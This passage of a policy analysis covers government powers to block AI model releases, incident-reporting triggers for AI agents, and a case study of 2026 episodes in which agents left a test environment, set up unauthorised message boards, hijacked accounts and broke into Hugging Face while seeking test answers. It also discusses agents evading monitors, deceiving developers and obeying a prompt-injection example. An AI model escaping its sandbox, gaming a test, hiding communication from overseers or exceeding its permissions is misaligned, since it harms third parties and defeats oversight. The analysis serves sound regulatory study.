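| US export controls, as used in June | No published standard for AI models | Commerce decides; the company has to seek a licence | Immediate | Mostly negotiation; very limited court review |
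| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | The Commission has to justify its decision | No fixed deadline; the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond | EU General Court |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, who must show "adequate evidence" | A provisional order takes effect at once | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court |
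| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government, before a judge | Depends on the court | A judge decides before the block |

**The EU.** Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, require a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but a provider that refuses can face the fines described in the first section. The Commission can order new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text of the article doesn't repeat this condition for a recall, although a recall is the harsher measure. But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall would be hard to defend if better safeguards were enough.

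The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in it legally binding. If the Commission orders a recall, the provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends it. These powers are new, so their speed in an emergency is largely untested.

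The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines this as a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on about the scale described in California's law.

The U.S. House bill sets deadlines for each stage. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It takes effect immediately, and the Secretary doesn't have to warn the developer first if the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, which means by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and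 lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The emergency section doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can't go to court until there is a final order, and the court can then overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A mistaken order could therefore last six weeks before the developer can bring an ordinary court challenge.

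In return, the developer would get protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. Congress gets a copy within three days. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The power also suits agents well because it covers internal use and later models derived from the blocked one. A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day.

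If Anthropic's account is right, the June jailbreak would probably not have met the bill's standard, because a few minor software flaws fall far short of a catastrophe. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency section. But the government could cite a lesser ground, such as espionage, and might then still be able to use export controls. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any national-security restriction on access to a model.

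**The Senate bill.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have, so it was unclear whether the blocking power would be easier or harder to use than the one in the House version.

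**Anthropic's draft.** In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). American courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to a judge first need not be slow. The harder problem is proving that the danger is imminent. If an agent evades its monitor in 30% of trials, there is a very good reason not to release it, but a judge might well find that no particular catastrophe is about to happen.

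Amodei's November essay seems to go further than the leaked draft. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process. That power would cover the agent that evades its monitor. Lifland supports it but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

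A good compromise would be to shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government at release. Before release, the developer has most of the evidence and can run more tests, so it should have to show that the risk is acceptable. After release, people depend on the model, so the government should have to justify turning it off. If the developer withholds test results or access, the burden should move back to the developer.

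### Does the United States now license AI models?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) says that the government has created a de facto licensing system. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the unpublished framework for voluntary review, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed licensing, the government had forced one company's models offline and OpenAI was waiting for approval to release its own. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they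 don't follow the voluntary route.

The system is in one way worse for companies than licensing, because a licence normally protects a holder who follows its conditions. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but Commerce still blocked it three days later.

Secret rules also make it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Conner imagines the government letting one political party use a powerful new model before an election while denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules outsiders might never find out if it did.

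The best argument for discretion is that officials sometimes have to act before anyone can write a suitable rule. Publishing the details of a jailbreak can also help attackers use it. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Conner himself accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

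These are good reasons to let officials use their judgement about the danger and to keep some evidence secret, but they don't justify hiding who decides, how long a block lasts or how a company can appeal. The government could publish all of that without helping hackers. Conner is therefore right about the lack of rules, even if both restrictions in June were justified.

Published rules may also be easier to defend in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short deadline and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor. If judges applied the same test to models, the FRONTIER Act's six weeks without ordinary court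 review could fail it.

### What a wrong decision costs

If the government blocks a safe model, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool they may depend on. Anthropic said the June order affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Some of those users were defending computer systems. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order. She thought that the testers had asked only what defenders normally ask and that the block hurt American defence.

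A wrong release can do far more harm. An agent may need only a few hours to break into a company's network and steal data, and turning it off afterwards doesn't recover what it took. A developer that has released a model's weights can't turn off the copies. Yet the US framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government has therefore applied its strictest controls to models that their developers can still withdraw.

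A rough calculation can help to compare the harm of blocking a safe agent with the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that blocking an agent costs its developer and customers $20 million a day and that further tests will take 18 days, so the block would cost $360 million. Suppose also that an unrestricted release of a dangerous agent would cause $10 billion of harm in that time. Blocking is then better than an unrestricted release if the chance that the agent is dangerous is above 3.6% ($360 million divided by $10 billion).

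Suppose the developer could instead limit the agent to vetted customers. This costs a quarter as much, $90 million, and prevents 80% of the harm, or $8 billion. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1.1%. A full block would cost another $270 million and prevent the other $2 billion of harm, so it makes sense only if the chance is above 13.5%. Between 1.1% and 13.5%, the restricted release is the best choice.

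The result also depends on what else attackers can use. If a rival's public model would let them do 90% of the same damage, the full block prevents just $1 billion of harm and is better than doing nothing only if the chance of danger is above 36%. So if Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 was true, the June order probably did little good, even if the jailbreak worked as the government feared.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and money is a poor measure of deaths. But the calculation suggests that officials should usually look for a restriction before considering a shutdown, and that a short hold to gather evidence can be well worth its cost. At $20 million a day, three days to reproduce a jailbreak would cost $60 million, a sixth of the cost of the full block.

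### A procedure for holding a release

The following procedure would suit a company, or a government with a legal power to block. The time limits are illustrative.

Anyone who asks for a hold should describe the harm they fear and supply a demonstration or test result. The developer should see this evidence the same day, under a duty of secrecy if necessary. An independent tester should then have 72 hours to try to reproduce the result, both on the model in question and on the best models already available to the public. In June, this procedure would have directly tested Anthropic's main claim. If the alleged harm could be severe and hard to reverse, the developer should restrict the risky function while the tester works.

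Inside the company, the independent judge described in the previous section should decide whether to hold, restrict or reverse a release. In government, one named official should decide, based on written advice from technical staff. That official should have no role in any other dispute with the company, and should give reasons within a few days and publish at least a summary of them. A court should be able to review the decision within two weeks.

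**Options short of refusal.** Rasser argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The 2026 cases suggest several such remedies. The decision-maker should choose the mildest one that would deal with the danger.

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable one tool, or send risky requests to a weaker model | The danger comes from one ability, such as hacking | Users may find another route to the same result |
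| Limit access to vetted customers | Defenders need the model before attackers get it | Someone has to choose the customers fairly |
| Cap the number of tasks | The harm is frequent but limited | It does little against a rare catastrophe |
| Allow only monitored internal use | The safeguards need more testing | The agent can still do damage from inside the company |
| Stop all use, including internal use | The agent evades monitoring or attacks outside systems | The stop may interrupt work on a fix |

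Stopping an agent suddenly can cause harm if it is halfway through moving a hospital's records or paying a company's staff. Unless those tasks are the source of the danger, the developer should let the agent finish them under supervision or hand them to a person.

The decision to hold a release should specify the test the model has to pass for the hold to be lifted. For a jailbreak, the test could require that the original method and 50 close variations all fail, and that a skilled team can't find a new jailbreak in 100 hours. The tester who confirmed the problem should run the test, and the decision-maker should have to respond within five days of a pass. A government hold should end automatically if the government doesn't produce enough evidence within 14 days. If the developer refuses to give the tester access, the hold should stay in place until the developer provides it. Once the hold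 is lifted, the developer can restore customer access in steps, starting with vetted customers, and stop if the problem returns.

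## Which events should have to be reported

How soon a regulator can act on a danger depends partly on the reporting trigger, which is the event or finding that starts the duty to report. The table follows a hypothetical AI agent that ends up attacking a hospital, from the earliest possible trigger to the latest.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | False alarms and burden | Legal exposure from reporting |
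| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | A test shows that the agent can break into hospital networks | Danger before anyone uses the agent | Many false alarms, because most capable models never cause the harm, but few reports per model | Low, though the report proves that the developer knew |
| Near-miss | The agent tries a stolen password, which the hospital has already changed | Weak safeguards that luck has hidden | Very many reports, and people will disagree about what nearly happened | Moderate, because the report shows that the developer had a warning |
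| Breach of control without harm | The agent gets in, looks around and leaves | Agents that exceed their limits | Fewer reports, but minor breaches may be common | Moderate to high, because the access may have been unlawful |
| Security breach | The agent copies patient records | Theft of data or model weights, including by human attackers | Few false alarms, and companies already investigate such breaches | High, because the victims may sue |
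| Actual harm | The hospital cancels operations and a patient dies | Only failures that have already hurt someone | Very few reports, but the cause may be in dispute | Highest |

Early triggers give a regulator time to act, but most of the reports will concern events that would never have hurt anyone. Late triggers produce fewer and more serious reports, but they are less useful for agents than for most products, because an agent can go from breaking in to shutting down a hospital's computers within minutes. A report made after the shutdown can only help prevent the next attack.

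A dangerous capability should probably be reported in a separate notice, not an incident report. The ability to hack is a lasting property of a model, so the developer needs to tell the regulator about it once, and again if later tests find something much worse. The notice matters most before release. A developer in California that discovers this ability in January, while only its own staff use the model, may not have to tell the state until its next quarterly summary.

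### California's four kinds of incident

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which in practice means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
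- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These thresholds produce odd results. A developer must report losing control of an agent if somebody breaks a wrist as a result, but probably doesn't have to report it if the agent destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer. The statute doesn't define "loss of control."

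Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt, so it matters most for agents. But an event has to meet every part of the clause. It doesn't cover an agent that openly exploits a gap in its restrictions, because that agent has deceived nobody, or one that lies to a customer or fools a monitor run by a company renting the model, because that agent hasn't deceived its developer. The exception for tests wouldn't apply if an agent broke out of a hacking test and hid this from the developer's monitors, because a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception.

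The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet in practice. To file a report, a developer has to tell the state that its model has become materially more likely to contribute to a catastrophe, so its lawyers will look hard for another way to interpret the evidence.

### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature originally chose a broader definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier version as tied to critical harm, a term also used in the dropped ban on risky releases. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also covered four kinds of event, even if no critical harm had happened, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it: a model acting on its own and not at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the developer's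 controls, and unauthorised use of the model.

An agent that broke out of a test and attacked a real company could have met that definition without injuring or deceiving anyone. But agents do many harmless things that no user specifically requested, so whether an event met the definition would have depended almost entirely on what counted as "demonstrable evidence".

The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's. New York improved on California's law in one respect, how much a developer must know before it has to report. A Californian developer has to report after "discovering" an incident, so a company that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the duty also starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

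### Why requiring death or injury excludes most agent failures

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no agent breakout so far has clearly met the Californian definition, and Illinois uses essentially the same one. This isn't surprising, because agents mostly act on computers and their failures usually result in stolen data, lost files, unauthorised payments or compromised servers. Physical injury usually requires something further to go wrong, such as a hospital losing access to its records during an operation.

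The developer may also never learn of the injury. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them to attack a water plant in November, the developer will know about the theft but may not know that its model was used in the attack. California's law doesn't require a report in March, because nobody has been hurt, and in November the developer may not know it owes one.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that reporting should be required before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Theft of a model's weights fits this description well. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

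One advantage of requiring harm is that people can usually agree on whether someone died, whereas "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to an agent that nobody can switch off. A law that requires reporting before harm occurs therefore has to describe the agent's actions much more precisely.

### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers much more than California's because it has no $1 billion minimum for property damage, and the breach of a right can be enough without any injury. But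 it has no equivalent of California's deception clause, so it covers an agent that deceives its developer only if one of the four results follows.

The duty also applies to unreleased models. According to a recital of the Act, which guides its interpretation, the duty arises if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu). It therefore covers an agent that does serious damage during an internal test.

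It is less clear how bad the damage has to be. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm" to health. To apply the clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to work out which EU obligations count and how a breach of each would show up in its own data. The draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued in September covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't settle this for general-purpose models.

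The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) seems to go further. It sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. However, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four results in the Act.

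The difference matters when an agent breaks into another company's systems. If the agent reads customers' names and addresses, it has probably infringed data protection law, and the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. If it breaks into a server holding only public code and damages nothing, none of the four results clearly applies. Fischer and Presta report that separate, non-binding Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

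Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be, while Fischer and Presta consider even that attack an unclear case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since the company reported the attack but not two other episodes. The Commission could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating in binding form that unauthorised access to another organisation's system is a serious incident in itself.

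### Breaches of control in the federal guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the definition that fits agents best, but it is voluntary. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator didn't foresee and ban it. The event can happen in development, evaluation or use, and doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

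The definition also covers more than hacking. The guidance mentions agents that move physical equipment without authorisation, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose a criminal hides the instruction "email me the user's passwords" on a web page, and an agent visits the page and obeys. This attack is called prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed, so they wouldn't class it as a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

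This exclusion makes sense for research into why agents act on their own initiative, but it suits a reporting duty less well. The owner of the passwords suffers the same loss whether or not an attacker was involved, and an agent that follows instructions on strangers' web pages has a dangerous defect. In the first few days, the developer may not know whether there was an attacker.

### Two bills in Congress

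The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the broadest trigger of all. Its sponsor introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models it covers, based on capability or other thresholds. A developer would have to report:

- behaviour that shows a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
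- theft of model weights, attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- abilities that could materially help cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or safety;
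- near-misses in any of these categories that posed a serious risk and that only luck prevented.

The Secretary could add further events by regulation.

The bill handles tests more carefully than California does. It only exempts behaviour that testers deliberately elicited if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. A test result that predicts production behaviour is therefore reportable, and a regulator would want to see it.

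But the clause on behaviour has no minimum severity. Coding agents often run into permission errors and try another route, and each such attempt might count as trying to "circumvent safeguards". If so, a single agent that does 2 million tasks a day and tries to exceed its permissions in one of every 10,000 would produce 200 reportable events a day, or 73,000 a year. The bill requires the Secretary to minimise undue burden, so what must be reported would depend largely on the regulations.

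The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four kinds of incident but removes the requirement of death or injury for theft of weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four would then be reportable without any harm. This small change in wording is a large improvement, but the bill still doesn't define loss of control. That definition matters far more than in California because the bill doesn't require an injury.

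| Definition | Breach of control without harm | Theft of weights | Near-misses | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York from 2027, Illinois | Only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it leads to death or injury | No | Binding |
| New York's 2025 version | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Yes, with the same evidence | No separate category | Replaced in 2026 |
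| EU AI Act | No | Only if it leads to a listed result | No | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, but open to dispute | Yes, but open to dispute | Only as background in a report on an actual incident | Voluntary |
| Federal guidance | Yes, if significant and uninstructed | Only if an agent does it uninstructed | Yes | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, including attempts | Yes, including credible attempts | Yes, if only luck prevented the event | Bill |
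| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for loss of control or deception | Yes | No | Bill |

### Should developers report near-misses?

Near-misses are worth collecting mainly because they are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Suppose a flaw lets agents escape their restrictions, and one escape in 200 causes serious harm. After 100 escapes, the chance that none has caused serious harm is still 61% (0.995 to the power of 100). A regulator that hears only about harm would probably not know about the flaw. If five developers had seen 20 escapes each, each might dismiss its own cases as flukes.

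Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near-misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for this. The EU Code mentions near-misses only as one of the patterns a company should describe when it reports a serious incident, so the regulator learns of these warnings after the incident has happened.

However, near-miss reports could easily overwhelm a regulator. Independent Australia, a news and opinion site, proposes a public register and defines a near-miss as a dangerous, unfair or materially incorrect outcome that a person, safeguard or accident stops from doing its full harm. This definition would cover serious cases, such as a benefits system that wrongly flags hundreds of people before staff step in, but also every materially wrong chatbot answer that a user corrects in time. No regulator could read all of these reports, and the important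 ones would be hard to find.

The House bill has a better filter, which would require a near-miss report only if something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm, such as a third party's action or a user's lack of skill. If a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to open a stolen account, no report is needed because the safeguard worked. A report is needed if the attempt fails only because the account's owner closed it the day before, since the same agent could succeed next time. But the regulator should also receive the total number of blocked attempts, because a jump from 10 a week to 1,000 could mean that the model has changed for the worse.

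A reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company with excellent monitoring that reports 500 near-misses would appear less safe than one with poor monitoring that finds only three, and its reports may also become evidence in a lawsuit. Even without this disincentive, automated monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

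Protecting the reports would help. The House bill would keep them out of court and stop governments from using them to regulate or penalise the developer that filed them, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a security or safety risk. People could still sue using other evidence of the same facts. The EU offers much less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a claimant from using its contents. California exempts reports from its public-records law, which keeps them from journalists but not necessarily from a court.

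The ban on using reports as evidence seems justified, but the ban on using them for regulation goes too far. If ten reports showed the same flaw in a company's monitoring, a regulator should be able to require a repair without first arguing that the flaw threatens public safety.

Voluntary disclosure can't replace a duty to report, because the company chooses what to disclose. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had promised the framework less than two weeks earlier, when it acknowledged an episode that it had not disclosed and that outside researchers had just made public. Still, the six reports show that a large developer can publish accounts of misbehaviour before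 a law requires it.

### Severity scores and escalation criteria

Severity scores could let a regulator collect reports of many events but closely read only those about the worst ones. NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to set these scores, which could reflect what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but the agencies leave a common scale for future work. Until there is one, two companies may give the same event different scores.

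Gomez and colleagues designed and tested a more complete system for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It consists of eight questions, answered in sequence. The first are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Next is whether any of three events occurred that need immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control. The remaining questions are whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether the harm crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near-miss that revealed a wider weakness.

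They worked through ten incidents, some of them in altered versions, and asked what the system would have done with the evidence available at different times. The system escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. A state-sponsored cyberattack triggered immediate escalation. An exposed database on a platform for agents had done little harm but could have done a great deal, so the near-miss question correctly produced an alert.

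Small harms that added up were harder to score. An image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5, so the scores reflected the severity only when the images were grouped. Even then, the harm reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine categories.

The ten cases are useful evidence about where such systems fail, but weak evidence that this one works, because the designers chose the incidents themselves and ten cases can't show how many false alarms the system would raise in a year. The system also discarded an alleged ricin plot as a near-miss. That may be right for an international body, but the country concerned would surely want a report.

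Two of the paper's ideas would transfer well to agents. The first is to group related events, as the EU's rules for banks already require for computer failures with the same root cause. If an agent takes $40 from each of 50,000 accounts, the thefts should be judged together as a $2 million loss. The second is to watch for a change in the rate of a common harm. If an agent normally deletes the wrong file twice per million tasks, the developer could report a rise to ten instead of reporting every deletion.

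### A model trigger for agents

The draft below combines the best parts of these definitions. It would supplement the existing harm-based triggers, which would still cover disasters an agent causes while obeying a criminal. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. A developer must report an event if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that one of its AI agents took an action that its operator had not authorised, and that the action did any of the following:
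   - gained access to another person's or organisation's system, account or money without permission;
   - disabled, evaded or deceived a safeguard;
   - copied a model's weights or ran a model outside the operator's monitoring;
   - contributed to a death, an injury or a loss of more than $100,000.
2. The duty applies in training, testing, internal use and after release, and whether or not an attacker prompted the action. It does not apply to behaviour that a test was designed to produce, if the behaviour and its effects stayed inside the test environment.
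3. If the agent attempted such an action and failed, the developer must report the attempt unless a safeguard stopped it. The developer must send the regulator a quarterly count of the attempts that safeguards stopped.
4. The developer may report events with the same cause in the same calendar month together. It must add up losses with the same cause when applying the $100,000 limit.
5. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to prove that the report was false, late or incomplete. A regulator may use it to require a repair.

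The phrase "reasonable grounds" in clause 1 comes from New York law and prevents a developer from delaying its report until its investigation ends. The "operator" is whoever runs the agent, which during a test is usually the developer. The list describes actions that a reviewer can look for in a log, so nobody has to decide whether the developer "lost control" or whether catastrophic risk "materially increased". An agent that switches off its own activity log has disabled a safeguard, but a coding agent that switches off a failing software test hasn't, because that test doesn't protect anyone from the agent.

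Clause 2 covers prompt injection, which the federal definition leaves out. It also limits the exemption for tests. A developer doesn't have to report the theft if testers tempt an agent to steal a password from a replica network, but must report it if the agent uses the same method on a real company.

Clause 3 separates cases where luck prevented harm from cases where safeguards worked. The quarterly count adds little work because the developer's monitors already record what they block, and it lets the regulator track changes over time. The count should also state what share of the agent's activity the monitors cover, so that a company can't look safer by monitoring less.

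The severity requirement and clause 4 keep the number of reports manageable. The agent that exceeds its permissions 200 times a day does so 73,000 times a year, and the House bill might require a report each time. If one in 100 of those cases meets clause 1, that leaves 730 a year. If five causes account for each month's cases, the developer files 60 reports a year.

Clause 5 reduces the penalty for reporting honestly but doesn't remove it. A hospital that suffers an attack can still sue and obtain the developer's logs, and a developer that reports a breach may still lose customers if the breach becomes public. A developer could also try to hide old documents from a court by attaching them to a report, so the protection should cover only what the developer wrote for the regulator.

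## How the reporting rules apply to the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems, filled a dormant wiki with messages, filed visa applications and sent the police a false tip. California officials said the worst of these incidents fell below the state's reporting threshold, and most of the others are even further below it. OpenAI formally reported the worst one to the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Most of the incidents fit the federal definition of a control incident, but that definition is only voluntary guidance.

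### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test answers. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

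The first signs had appeared two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI, with two exceptions. The 27 June warning comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, cited in Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). The May activity on Hugging Face comes from a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

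| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| May | Agents hijack some Hugging Face users' accounts and probe the site for weaknesses |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
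| 27 June | After an automated security alert, another team finds more evidence of the activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the service; agents set up a new message board |
| 9 July | An agent takes control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |
| 11–12 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
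| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first note to work out what its agents were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the attack days earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July outage didn't know about the message board, although a team had seen an agent using it in late May. If they had known, they might not have restarted the hacking tests. The outside investigators examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of what staff knew in May comes from OpenAI alone.

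About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI had disclosed access to four more services.

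Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before disclosing it publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before announcing its own role. A Commission official confirmed this on 31 July and said Anthropic had done the same for its incident, as quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

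### Other episodes involving OpenAI's models

In May, OpenAI agents also took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, and used it as a forum. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, as SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

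A week after the wiki report, independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, also in May. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal incident report. OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki episode either.

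On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model. KQED reports that the model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

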